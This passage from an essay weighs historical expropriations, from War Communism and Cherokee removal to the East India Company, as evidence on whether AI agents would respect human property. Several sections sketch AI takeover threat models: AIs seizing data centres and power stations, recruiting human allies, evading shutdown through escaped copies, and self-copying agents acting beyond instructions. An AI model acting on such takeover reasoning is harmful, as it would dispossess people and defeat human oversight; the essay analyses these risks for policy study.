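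Democracy did not reliably protect landowners either. *The political economy of land reform enactments* (Bhattacharya, Mitra and Ulubasoglu, 2019) used a wider definition, counted 372 major land reform laws in 165 countries between 1900 and 2010, and found that transitions to democracy made reforms in favour of the poor more likely. The two studies disagree about which regimes redistribute, partly because they count different things, but in both, owners lose land when somebody else gains control of the law.

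### Whether large shifts need violence

In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that since the Stone Age, large falls in inequality have nearly always followed one of four shocks: mass-mobilisation war, revolution, state collapse or plague. In Japan, for example, the richest 1 per cent's share of income fell from about 20 per cent in 1938 to about 6 per cent in 1945, after wartime controls, inflation and bombing.

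In *Richer and More Equal* (2024), the economist Daniel Waldenström argues that wealth became more equal in Western countries during the twentieth century mainly because ordinary people acquired houses and pensions, and that war and taxation mattered less than Scheidel and others believe. Other critics point to Latin America, where inequality fell in the 2000s without a war. Scheidel considers that fall modest and doubts that it will last.

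Even if Scheidel is right, his thesis does not refute Hanson's. Scheidel measures inequality, which can stay the same even when a country's leading firms are all replaced. He also counts plague as a violent shock, although workers earned higher wages after the Black Death without stealing anything. His evidence does suggest that in normal times, those at the top have seldom lost a large part of their relative wealth quickly. This is somewhat encouraging for humans who own nearly everything, provided that times stay normal.

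In *Ian Morris on whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion*, the Stanford historian Ian Morris says that every major shift in the world's balance of wealth and power has come with "massive amounts of violence". The word "every" is hard to defend, because the American economy overtook Britain's in the late nineteenth century without a war between them, and China's has since overtaken Japan's peacefully. But two world wars did much to end Britain's position as a great power, and China's rise is still under way. Even when violence accompanies a shift, it may not have caused it.

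Morris is nonetheless optimistic about AI. In the full 80,000 Hours interview, he says violence has declined among humans because strong states have made people lose more by it than they gain. He does not hit students with a rock when they contradict him, and Bill Gates does not raise a private army, because neither would gain from it. Morris thinks powerful AIs would look to humans much as great states look to individuals today, so only a madman would attack them.

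That argument is about deterrence, and it better explains why humans would not attack AIs than why AIs would not attack humans. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, made a similar objection, pointing out that a government that lives off oil needs an army to hold the wells but needs a productive population much less. He thought AIs that did all the work themselves would be in a similar position and could take over at little risk. Morris replied that machines might not want land, and that he struggled to think of resources over which they would compete with humans. Data centres and power stations seem fairly obvious examples of such resources.

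The past century may also be unusual. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives two reasons why modern experience could make people underrate competition. Incomes are far above subsistence, so societies can keep practices that put them at a disadvantage. Technology also changes so fast that no set of institutions has time to drive out the others. If growth per head eventually stopped, both conditions could end. This is slightly at odds with Assadi's later confidence in property rights, since an institution that survived the past century might not survive under harsher conditions.

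### War Communism as a test

Assadi's main historical evidence that seizure ruins an economy is War Communism, under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, requisitioned grain and banned private trade from 1918 to 1921. Output collapsed, but Russia was also fighting a civil war.

*Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922* (Harrison and Markevich, 2012) gives yearly estimates for the territory that became the Soviet Union. The figures below are percentages of the 1913 level.

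| | 1917 | 1918 | 1919 | 1921 | 1922 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale industry | 73 | 31 | 17 | 16 | 22 |
| Small-scale industry | 78 | 74 | 49 | 49 | 54 |
| Agriculture | 80 | 61 | 53 | 45 | 54 |
| Total output per head | 77 | 47 | 41 | 37 | 43 |

Russia's output per head fell by about a fifth during four years of world war, then nearly halved in the next two years. The timing suggests that the seizure of property caused much of the second fall. The steepest drop came in 1918, before the heaviest fighting between the Red and White armies, and was concentrated in the sectors that the state took over first. The Bolsheviks nationalised large industry in June 1918 but did not extend public ownership to the smallest workshops until November 1920. In 1918, output fell by more than half in large industry but by only a twentieth in small industry.

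The comparison is imperfect, however. Large factories had grown by filling orders for a war that ended for Russia in March 1918, and they depended on railways that had almost stopped running. Small industry's output fell by a third in 1919, before the state had taken over most of the sector. The records for 1918 are also the worst of the period.

Farming offers a better test because some provinces saw no fighting. Between 1917 and 1919, peasants reduced the area they sowed by 20 per cent in provinces with fighting and by 12 per cent in provinces without it. If the two groups were otherwise alike, local fighting explains about 8 of the 20 percentage points. The other 12 reflect conditions the provinces shared, which included runaway inflation and a shortage of goods to buy as well as requisitioning. The historian Lars Lih has pointed out that peasants with nothing to buy had little reason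 to grow a surplus, even before anyone confiscated it.

Harrison and Markevich conclude that confiscation and rule by decree were probably the first cause of the disruption, though they note that there is still no definitive study of the subject. They add that the economy did not revive when the fighting died down. It recovered only in 1922, after the government had allowed private trade again and the harvest had improved. Bad weather had made the 1921 harvest worse, so policy only partly explains the famine and the recovery.

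A collapse on this scale can also happen without confiscation. According to official figures, Russian incomes fell by about two-fifths in the 1990s, when the state was giving up property and there were only minor wars. Markevich and Harrison think these figures overstate the loss to consumers.

On balance, War Communism supports Assadi's claim that seizing property from people whose work you need does you great harm, but it gives much less support to his claim that this harm would prevent the seizure. In the spring of 1918, Lenin thought the civil war was already won, and he recommended harsh central control as a peacetime policy. Trotsky later recalled, in a passage quoted in *The case for AI property rights*, that Lenin expected socialism to make Russia the greatest state in the world within half a year. The Bolsheviks tightened the system in 1920 as the fighting eased, and they gave it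 up only when rebellious sailors and peasants threatened a new civil war. Although they had badly misjudged the harm, they kept power for seventy years.

### Legal takings and small groups of victims

Many of the worst expropriations were legal when they happened, though Hanson speaks of "lawful and peaceful" change as though the two went together. The Nazis robbed Jews through tax codes, registration orders and published decrees. Amin and the Bolsheviks also took property by decree. Asking only whether a taking broke the law at the time will miss most of the cases in which the taker also wrote the law.

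International law adds an outside standard, though a vague one. Resources' *Expropriating the Foreigner* describes a 1962 United Nations resolution under which a state that takes foreign-owned resource companies should pay "appropriate" compensation, in line with its own rules and international law. People disagree about how much that is. Suppose a mine has a book value of 40, would have sold for 100 before anyone expected a seizure, and sells for 60 once rumours spread. A government that pays 60 can say it has paid the market price and more than the book value, but the owner is 40 worse off than before the rumours.

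Whether taking property hurts the economy depends a lot on who loses it. After the Second World War, Japan's government, under American occupation, forced landlords to sell about a third of the country's farmland. Inflation soon made the payments nearly worthless. Farming did not collapse, because the tenants who now owned the land had already been working it. Albertus counts Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as the successes of land reform. In all three, tenants received family-sized plots and generous subsidies, and within a generation their children were attending school instead of working in the fields.

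These landlords are probably the closest historical match for human shareholders in an automated economy, because they lived off property that other people worked and production continued without them. Taking their land did not cause a general fear of seizure, partly because the reform gave a much larger group secure property of its own. This counts against the precedent argument. The landlords kept their lives, their votes and usually some land because their governments treated them as citizens.

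The Nazis' robbery of German Jews, a small minority, also did not by itself make most other owners' property insecure. Most other Germans with property kept it, and many bought Jewish firms cheaply. The economic historians Christoph Buchheim and Jonas Scherner concluded in 2006 that the regime generally respected the private property of industrial companies, even during the war, though many owners later lost heavily through war and defeat. Assadi draws the opposite lesson from Martin Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor who at first supported Hitler and turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of Jewish descent, including some in his own congregation. Assadi takes this as a sign that attacks on one group's rights spread to others. These attacks did spread, but mainly to people the Nazis targeted for their Jewish ancestry.

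Uganda's Asians were about 1 per cent of the population, but they earned perhaps a fifth of the national income and ran much of the country's trade and manufacturing. Idi Amin expelled most of them in 1972, and manufacturing output fell by about two-thirds between then and 1979. Misrule and a war with Tanzania contributed to the fall, but so did the loss of the Asian owners, whom the new owners could not replace. How much others depend on a group therefore protects it more than its size does, though that dependence did not stop Amin from expelling the Asians.

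Rulers can also gain from expropriation while the country loses. *Political regimes and redistribution* (Albertus 2011) found that dictators who expropriated elites tended to stay in office longer than those who did not. Taking a rival's land removes a source of opposition, and giving it to the poor wins supporters.

### Why governments stopped seizing so many foreign firms

The history of foreign companies is more hopeful, because governments that could have seized them mostly stopped doing so. Kobrin counted 83 acts of expropriation in 1975, the peak year, and the number then fell quickly. Minor (1994), in *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992*, found that the decline continued and expected it to last because many developing countries were protecting foreign investors and selling off state companies.

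The fall came partly because governments had already taken what they most wanted. Oil-producing countries, for example, made foreign companies give up their ownership during the early 1970s. Kobrin added that governments became better at taxing and regulating foreign firms, so they could get much of the benefit without running the business. This resembles Olson's settled bandit, who taxes people instead of taking everything they own.

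After Mexico ran out of funds to pay its creditors in 1982, banks also cut their lending to developing countries, which made foreign investors more valuable. In an earlier article, *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity*, Minor doubted that political instability explained expropriation and suggested looking at economic performance instead.

Treaties probably played only a small part in the initial drop in expropriations. The number of bilateral investment treaties, which let investors take a government to outside arbitration, rose from under 400 at the end of the 1980s to more than 1,800 ten years later. By then, expropriations had already been rare for years, though the treaties may have helped to keep them rare.

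Some governments may have switched to less open ways of taking property. *Covert Confiscation* (Esberg and Perlman, 2021) studied expropriations in developing countries from 1960 to 2006 and found that governments under tighter political constraints were more likely to force a sale or renegotiate a contract than to nationalise a firm openly. A government can also take from foreigners by refusing to repay them, so a count of nationalisations alone would have missed the wave of defaults in the 1980s. *Sovereign Theft* (Tomz and Wright, 2008) studies default and expropriation together. Soviet Russia did both in 1918, when it repudiated war debts of about $4.5 billion.

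Open seizures became more frequent again from the mid-1990s, though they stayed well below the level of the 1970s. They clustered in mining and oil, and rose and fell with mineral prices. This fits the condition for when actors take rather than trade. An oil field keeps producing under a new owner and is worth more to seize when prices rise, whereas a car plant may stand idle without its parent company's parts and designs. Human-owned power stations and data centres would be more like the oil field for AIs that could run them without human help.

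## What happened when unequal societies met

Many of the peoples who met European settlers and empires had no outside protector and no court that both sides obeyed, whereas a foreign oil company that lost its wells could ask its own government for help. The history of these peoples is therefore a closer match for the situation of humans facing AI agents that no state could punish. Even so, the stronger side often paid for land and sometimes left it alone for generations.

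### Treaties and battles in North America

By the twentieth century the United States had paid about $800 million for Indian land, according to the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*. *Raid or Trade?*, by the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney (1994), tries to explain why settlers and tribes often bargained at first but fought more later.

In their model, two groups that claim the same land can fight or negotiate. The taking-or-trading condition already counts the cost of fighting, and this model adds the cost of reaching a bargain. Candela and Geloso (2020), in *Trade or raid*, restate the model as a rule that a side does better by trading when fighting would cost it more than the gains from fighting and the cost of trading combined. Suppose settlers want land worth 100 to them. They are sure to win it if they fight a war costing 150, but they could also buy it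 for 40 after spending 10 on negotiations. War would leave them 50 worse off, while buying the land would leave them 50 better off.

Negotiating with Native American tribes was easier in the East than in the West. As The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* explains, most eastern tribes farmed land that other tribes recognised as theirs, while Plains tribes followed the bison and found it harder to enforce a claim to land. Some western tribes also had no leader who could make the warriors keep a deal.

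It also matters who pays for the war. If taxpayers elsewhere cover 140 of the 150, the same settlers gain 90 by fighting and only 50 by buying, although the country as a whole still loses. Anderson and McChesney thought a standing army had this effect, because settlers who relied on a local militia fought and paid for their own wars, while a regular army moved the cost to taxpayers. It also created a class of soldiers "whose personal welfare increases with warfare". In 1866 General Sherman complained that he could not see how to make "a decent excuse for an Indian war".

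The record broadly fits. In every decade from 1790 to 1840, treaties with Indians far outnumbered battles, according to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Over the next three decades battles outnumbered treaties, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply while treaties stopped. Wooster's *Military-Indian Conflict* reports that the army had fought more than 1,500 battles and skirmishes against Indians by 1900.

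But a lot else changed in those years. Accounts of the argument disagree on when the standing army arrived: Reason dates it to the Mexican War of the 1840s and The American Conservative to the years after the Civil War. The settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. In 1862 Congress chartered a railway to the Pacific and promised to extinguish Indian title along the route. VoxEU's *European recessions and Native American conflict* finds that recessions in Europe made conflict with Native Americans more likely, presumably because they sent more emigrants west, a cause unrelated to the American army. The treaty count is also misleading after 1871, when Congress abolished treaty-making, partly because the House of Representatives resented being left out of it. The government went on acquiring land by statute and executive order.

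Newer evidence suggests instead that state institutions reduced violence. Allen, Anderson and Diao (2026), in *Native-Settler Violence and Weak Institutions on the American Frontier*, collected violent encounters involving more than 200 tribes in 21 western states. Deaths were concentrated in California and the Southwest between 1840 and 1870. They used mine discoveries to identify where settlers arrived early, and found that small groups in counties with almost no government drove most conflicts and that the killing stopped when state institutions arrived. Fewer people died where the tribe had a strong hierarchy and military strength.

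The absence of a state does not always lead to bloodshed, however. The Acadians, French settlers around the Bay of Fundy, lived beside the Mi'kmaq without violence for more than a century, until the British deported most of the Acadians in 1755. Candela and Geloso argue that peace held because neither group could make outsiders pay for a war, and because both made decisions by consensus. In Quebec, by contrast, the French Crown sent 1,200 soldiers in 1665 to a colony of 3,215 people, and taxpayers across the empire paid for them. It also helped that the Acadians made much of their farmland by draining tidal marshes, so they took less of the Mi'kmaq's hunting land.

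California's miners differed from the Acadians in ways that, under the trade model, should make violence more likely. Many planned to get rich and leave, so they had little to gain from lasting good relations with Native people. They could also pass on some of the cost of fighting, because the state borrowed over a million dollars to pay volunteer companies and Congress repaid much of it. Federal agents negotiated 18 treaties with Californian tribes in 1851 and 1852, but the Senate rejected them and kept them secret. The Native population fell from perhaps 150,000 in the 1840s to about 30,000 in the 1870s.

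### Buying under threat

Even where settlers bought land, the price is hard to attribute to free exchange. In *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, the law professor Eric Kades agrees with Anderson and McChesney that the United States took few acres by direct force. But he calls the choice between raiding and trading a false dichotomy, because American negotiators mixed purchase with bluff, bribery, fraud and threats.

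Kades thinks Indian land was bought rather than seized because war was expensive. In King Philip's War of the 1670s, Indians damaged or destroyed over half the towns in Plymouth Colony, and one in twelve of its adult men died. George Washington advised Congress in 1783 to buy land because it would cost less than driving the owners out. The essayist Pelatiah Webster agreed that it was "much cheaper to purchase their lands, than to dispossess them".

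In Kades's simplified version of the bargaining, a peaceful transfer creates a gain of 10, and each side can be tough or conciliatory.

| | Indians tough | Indians conciliatory |
|---|---|---|
| **United States tough** | US 2, Indians 0 | US 9, Indians 1 |
| **United States conciliatory** | US 3, Indians 7 | 5 each |

If both sides stand firm, they fight, and the war wastes most of the gain. A tribe that is sure the Americans will stand firm gets 1 by giving way and nothing by fighting, so it gives way. If the Americans were equally sure that the tribe would stand firm, they would settle for 3. Most of the gain therefore goes to the side that can convince the other it will stand firm, and the Americans had better information, a more united government and more ways to divide their opponents.

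Government buyers also faced no rival bidders. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823) the Supreme Court held that only the federal government could acquire Indian land, which confirmed a long-standing ban on private purchases. Disease further weakened the sellers. New England's Native population fell from about 70,000 in 1600 to under 12,000 by 1675, and settlement reduced the game the survivors relied on, which made their remaining land worth less to them.

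Spread over the 1.9 billion acres of the contiguous states, $800 million is about 42 cents an acre. From 1820, the government sold public land to settlers for at least $1.25 an acre. Wood (1992) studied the terms of the treaties in *The elasticity of force* and concluded that the government used its military strength to reduce the prices it paid.

*Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) models land purchases made under the threat of war. The settlers first choose how much violence to use, and the Indigenous group chooses how much to resist. The settler government then makes an offer for the land, and war follows if the group refuses. In equilibrium, the settlers use violence before the offer because it lowers the price. Outright seizure is less likely if the group depends on the settler economy, because a dependent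 group values the payment more and will accept less. Humans who relied on AI agents for food, power and medicine would be in a similar position. They might never be attacked but still have to sell at whatever price the AIs offered.

### The Cherokee

The Cherokee did almost everything that advocates of a shared legal system could ask of a weaker party. Thomas Jefferson had wanted Indians to give up hunting for modern farming, which needed much less land, and to sell the land they no longer needed. He wrote in 1803 that he would be glad to see influential Indians run up debts at government trading posts, because they would then sell land to pay those debts. The Cherokee took up plough farming, and some ran plantations worked by enslaved people. They adopted a written constitution in 1827 and started a newspaper the next year.

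Georgia still wanted the Cherokee land, especially after prospectors found gold on it. The state declared that its laws applied there. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which allowed the president to exchange land west of the Mississippi for Indian land in the East. The House vote was 102 to 97.

The Cherokee sued Georgia, but in 1831 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, ruling that they were a "domestic dependent nation" and not a foreign state. In 1832, in a case brought by a missionary whom Georgia had imprisoned, the Court ruled that the state's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce it, and the state gave Cherokee land to its citizens by lottery. In 1835 a small faction signed a removal treaty without the authority of the Cherokee government, and the Senate ratified it by one vote. In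 1838 soldiers began forcing about 16,000 people west, and perhaps 4,000 died.

Assadi argues that removal was irrational for the United States. In *The case for AI property rights*, he attributes it to racist ideology and the government's inability to keep white settlers off Cherokee land. He says the broken promises made other tribes less willing to negotiate and worsened later wars. On AXRP, he describes Jefferson's plan as a "semi-coerced sale" that would have been economically rational, though not necessarily just.

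The Seminole of Florida fought removal from 1835 to 1842. About 1,500 US soldiers died in the war, which cost the United States at least $30 million, roughly a year of federal spending at the time. But tribes kept signing treaties with the government, including 52 between 1853 and 1856 that covered some 174 million acres. Those tribes had good reason to distrust the United States, but refusing to sell would probably have left them with less. The major Plains wars came a generation after removal, when railways, gold and the slaughter of the bison had given people new reasons to fight.

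Assadi also treats the United States as a single actor. A Georgian who won a farm in the lottery gained a great deal from removal and bore almost none of the burden of a war in Florida or Dakota, and Jackson gained supporters. The Cherokee could not vote, so the people who made the decision could ignore their losses. Removal could therefore leave the country worse off and still benefit those who pushed for it. White landowners in Georgia had little reason to fear they would be next, because removal clearly applied only to Native Americans.

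A group of AI agents might do the same, seizing human property for itself while all other owners shared the harm from weaker confidence in property rights. The precedent argument works only if those who decide on a seizure suffer enough of that harm to deter them.

Indigenous communities in Michigan faced the same federal removal policy in the 1830s, but most stayed. Only 651 of about 8,000 people moved west. By 1850, some 6,000 were living on reservations or on land they had bought at public sales with their treaty payments. Settlers wanted Michigan's land much less than Georgia's, and that weaker demand probably protected Indigenous owners in Michigan better than the Supreme Court protected the Cherokee.

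### India, Mexico and Tasmania

Assadi responds more broadly to stories of conquest by arguing that the winners seldom took everything. One of his examples is British India, where more than 500 princes still ruled about two-fifths of the territory at independence in 1947. Under the treaties, a prince typically kept his throne and most of his revenue but gave up his foreign policy and paid for troops under British command. Britain sent few settlers and needed local rulers to collect taxes and keep order.

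The East India Company's treaty arrangements with Indian princes nearly broke down in the 1850s, when the Company annexed several states whose rulers had died without an heir it recognised, and then took the large kingdom of Awadh. A huge revolt followed in 1857. Most of the major princes stayed loyal, but the seizures had alarmed other owners, and the British changed their policy in response. The Crown took over from the Company, promised to respect the princes' treaties, and largely stopped annexing states.

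The protection ended when the British left India. Assadi notes that the rulers of Hyderabad lost their lands in 1948. India's army had invaded the state that year. The new constitution guaranteed the former princes an income, but in 1971 Parliament amended the constitution to abolish it.

In Mexico, Spain rewarded the city-state of Tlaxcala, which had supplied many of the soldiers who defeated the Aztecs, by letting it keep its own government and much of its land and by exempting it from some burdens. Moctezuma's daughter Isabel received a large estate, and some of his descendants joined the Spanish nobility. Assadi explains this as a way to make the country easier to run, since people already recognised these families as rulers.

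Ordinary people fared much worse. Spanish grantees collected tribute and forced labour from whole towns, and epidemics killed most of the population within a century. Spaniards then took over much of the land the dead had left. Filan raised a related objection on AXRP, that the Romans often enslaved people they conquered. Assadi replied that this was not typical even of Rome. He also told a story in which the Mongols supposedly planned to kill the people of northern China and turn their fields into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them that taxing farmers would bring in more.

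Assadi finds Tasmania the hardest case to explain away. Rising seas had cut the island off about 12,000 years earlier, and its small population had few tools by the time the British settled there in 1803. There was some trade at first. Sealers and hunters exchanged dogs, flour and tobacco for skins, and obtained women by barter or abduction. In the 1820s colonists spread across the grasslands with sheep. Convicts did most of the work, so the settlers had little use for Aboriginal labour. Several thousand Aboriginal people had lived on the island in 1803. By the mid-1830s, after a war of raids and reprisals, the government had moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where most soon died.

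The settlers could have bargained with the Tasmanians, but they had little need to. Assadi says negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with, but this is doubtful. A government agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded most of the remaining bands to give themselves up by making promises that the government did not keep. The colony's governor, George Arthur, later regretted that Britain had not made a treaty at the start.

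Assadi's other explanation is stronger. He points out that Tasmanians and Europeans had never shared a system of property, whereas AIs would start out in the human one. But the Cherokee shared a property system with American settlers by the 1820s at the latest, and they were still dispossessed.

### Conquest by a few hundred men

Assadi's examples concern how conquerors treated people after winning. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, examines how so few people could win at all. It argues that a small group with somewhat better technology and strategy can occasionally conquer a large region, even if it starts with a tiny share of the world's resources. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men in 1519. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque took the port of Malacca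 in 1511 with little more than a thousand. Kokotajlo concluded that an AI might not need an overwhelming lead to take over.

Historians would stress that such numbers leave out disease and divisions among Native peoples, which Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) gives more weight than Spanish weapons. Tens of thousands of local allies joined Cortés in besieging the Aztec capital, after smallpox had killed an emperor and many of the city's defenders. When the Spanish invaded the Inca empire, an epidemic had probably killed its previous ruler, and two of his sons had just fought a civil war over the succession.

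Kokotajlo could answer that disease did not help Afonso in the Indian Ocean, where people had long been exposed to the same infections as Europeans. After readers raised the point about disease, Kokotajlo added a caveat that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption. Afonso also gained less than Cortés and Pizarro. He seized ports from which Portugal could tax passing trade, and left the large inland states alone.

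Allies make the precedent more worrying in one respect. Tlaxcala joined Cortés to defeat its old enemy, the Aztecs, and did fairly well as a result. AI agents trying to take over could likewise offer some humans security and a share of the gains. They would then need far less strength of their own, and a human property owner's safety might depend on having sided with the winners.

### What protected the weaker side

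Four conditions recur in these cases, though none guaranteed that people would keep their land.

| Weaker side | Stronger side needed its people | Shared law | Outside ally | Settlers | Land kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian princes | Yes | Treaties | None | Few | About two-fifths of India |
| Tlaxcala | Yes | Spanish courts | Spain, against the Aztecs | Partly restrained | Much of it at first |
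| Cherokee in Georgia | Hardly | Treaties and US courts | None by 1830 | Unrestrained | None |
| Tasmanians | Hardly | None | None | Unrestrained | None |

Shared law did little to protect the Cherokee once the president would not enforce it. Local people were safer when the stronger side needed them, but that need gave it a reason to keep them alive and working, not to leave them free or rich. Outside allies helped a great deal while they remained. Around the Great Lakes, tribes and Europeans had to accommodate each other as long as neither could get its way by force, and the tribes' position weakened as France and then Britain withdrew.

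Governments often failed to control their own settlers. In 1807 Congress allowed the army to remove squatters from Indian and federal land, but the army seldom did. As squatters gained votes, Congress changed its policy, and from 1841 a general law let them buy, at the minimum price, the public land they had occupied. A promise by leading AI agents to respect human property would give little protection if they could not stop other AIs from taking it, or if they later decided to recognise those AIs' claims to what they had taken.

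Any comparison of this kind depends on which cases people remember. Cortés is famous because he won, but Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Florida's Indians also drove off several other Spanish expeditions. Listing only the conquests makes takeover by a small group look much easier than it was. Violence also gets more attention than trade. The economist P. J. Hill, reviewing a history of the overland trails, cites a count of 362 emigrants killed by Indians between 1840 and 1860, about 18 a year, and 426 Indians killed by whites.

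Surviving records can also be biased toward people who kept their property. Royal families leave deeds, lawsuits and descendants with titles, so an Aztec princess who kept an estate is easier to trace than villagers who lost their fields. Peoples who died out early may have left no record of what they owned.

### Animals

People who expect AI to ignore human property sometimes say that humans do not trade with ants. Assadi replies that people might hire ants if they could talk to them, an argument from Katja Grace's *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023). Grace added that ants could agree to stay out of kitchens in return for food, though people could not rely on them to keep the deal.

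Her argument works best for services. Someone who wants a pipe cleaned would gain by trading with the ants, but someone who wants to build on their nest would not. Assadi adds that it is hard to bargain with somebody who wants to eat you. People can communicate with horses and dogs well enough to give them orders, but the owner still sets the terms. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from over 25 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, once tractors and trucks could do their work.

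Wild animals mostly lose their habitat because people want the land for something else. An orangutan that could talk could object to a palm-oil plantation, and many people would presumably listen, but it could offer the planter nothing worth as much as the forest. The Cherokee could talk to Georgia, and they published a newspaper in English and hired a former US attorney general, who argued their case and won.

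## Companies as non-human owners, and the law on AI agents

Companies own a large share of the world's factories, patents and office buildings. Most of them pay their suppliers and leave their neighbours' property alone, even when the neighbours are much weaker. Hanson finds this encouraging. Whether it is good evidence about AI depends on what makes companies behave this way, and on whether that would also work on an AI agent.

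### What holds a company to the law

A company exists only because a state has registered it. Registration gives it an official address and a representative who accepts legal papers. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, explains that an unpaid supplier can therefore sue the company without tracking down its shareholders. If the supplier wins, a court can order the company's bank to hand over the money.

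Courts can also punish people inside companies. Jeffrey Skilling, who ran the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001, spent about twelve years in prison for fraud. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) argues that deterring companies ultimately depends on individuals' fear of prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders.

Courts rarely dissolve a large company, but its customers and staff can put it out of business. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had about 85,000 employees when prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice in 2002. Clients left within months, and the firm gave up auditing before a judge had sentenced it. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. A company also needs staff to carry out a plan to rob a competitor, and any of them may refuse or go to the police.

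An AI agent has none of this in its own right. At present its owner supplies most of it.

| What restrains a company | Agent owned by a company | Agent with no owner |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The owner's | None |
| Assets that courts can seize | The owner's | Whatever courts can find |
| Officers whom courts can jail | The owner's | None |
| Dissolution | The owner can switch it off | Works only if no copy escapes |
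| Human staff and customers | The owner's | Possibly none |

If AI agents could own property, courts could seize it, but ownership would not provide anyone to jail or any employees who might refuse an order. Switching an agent off is a harsher sanction than most companies ever face, but it works only on copies that somebody can find and control.

### The East India Company

Companies have escaped these restraints before. Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. For a century and a half it mostly traded, partly because it was too weak to do much else. When it attacked Mughal shipping in the 1680s, the emperor Aurangzeb's forces seized its trading posts and besieged Bombay, and the Company had to pay a fine and ask for pardon.

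Then the Mughal empire began to break up. The Company hired Indian soldiers to guard its posts, and in 1757 about 3,000 of its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, after the Company had secretly won over one of his commanders. In 1765, after another victory, the emperor Shah Alam II granted the Company the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. It had been shipping silver to India to pay for cloth, but now it could buy Bengal's cloth with Bengal's taxes. The directors wanted dividends both before and after 1765, but taking wealth had become easier. By 1803 the Company's army had some 200,000 men.

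Throughout this time the Company was a chartered company with directors in London, and Parliament could change the law under which it operated. But a letter to Calcutta and its reply took about a year. An inquiry in 1695 had also found the Company bribing politicians, and by the 1760s many members of Parliament owned its shares. Parliament first responded to the new revenue in 1767, by demanding £400,000 a year of it. Famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770 and killed at least a million people, perhaps many more. The Company kept collecting tax, and took in more in 1771 than in 1768.

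| Year | What Parliament did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Limited dividends and created a governor-general | The Company needed a £1.4 million loan |
| 1784 | Put a government board over its Indian policy | Debt, wars and reports of abuse |
| 1813 | Ended its monopoly of trade with India | Rival merchants |
| 1833 | Ended its trading altogether | Rival merchants |
| 1858 | Transferred its territories to the Crown | The revolt of 1857 |

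The first serious restraint came eight years after the Company took over Bengal's taxes, and the last came 93 years after the takeover. The first restraint resulted more from the Company's lack of money than from law, since the Company had to accept conditions in return for the loan. A tougher bill failed in 1783 after the Company campaigned against it and George III pressed the House of Lords to vote it down. From 1793 the Company's charter ran for twenty years at a time, so Parliament could set new terms at each renewal.

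The people of Bengal had no vote in this. Some British politicians took up their cause, and the House of Commons impeached Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, but the Lords acquitted him after a seven-year trial. Britain eventually brought the Company under control, but it did not return what the Company had taken from Indians, and the Crown kept collecting the taxes after it took over.

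Even this late and partial restraint depended on the Company's need for Britain. It borrowed money and sold its goods in London and relied on the Royal Navy, and its shareholders were subject to British courts. An AI agent that could collect a region's revenue by itself might not need such support.

### How companies change company law

A company can also loosen the rules it faces without force, by registering in another state. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, then worth about $56 billion, in a case brought by a shareholder with nine shares. Musk urged companies to leave Delaware, and Tesla moved its registration to Texas. Other companies began to consider leaving too.

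Delaware could not easily ignore them, because corporate taxes and fees bring the state more than $2 billion a year, roughly a third of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). In March 2025 the legislature made it harder for small shareholders to challenge deals between a company and the person who controls it. Most such deals are now protected if either independent directors or the other shareholders approve them, whereas courts had often required both. Supporters said the courts had become unpredictable and that the change restored balance. Delaware's supreme court reinstated Musk's pay package in December 2025 without relying on the new law.

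Small investors kept their shares, but their right to sue is now weaker. The companies have no vote in Delaware, but they won the change because they could take their fees elsewhere. AI agents that generated much of a state's revenue would have the same leverage, and could probably move more easily than Tesla did.

### Who owns an agent's earnings and answers for its acts

AI agents are still property in late 2026, so whatever they earn belongs to their owners. The people and companies that own or use them are also legally responsible for most of what they do. In 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds for bereavement fares, the airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. Since January 2026, California has barred developers and users of AI from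 arguing in their defense that it acted autonomously. Lawsuits over break-ins by AI agents also target developers.

That leaves cases where nobody can tell whose agent did the damage. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder who lets an AI agent speed up her internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because her network has been using a defence contractor's network. Every company involved says its agents stayed within their instructions. Some agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that approved the connection.

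### Which legislatures have ruled out AI persons

Four American states have passed laws against AI legal personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. AI Frontiers counts similar bills in twelve states since 2022. Such bills tend to pass easily. Tennessee's House voted 93 to 2 for its law, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), and Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2 in March, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

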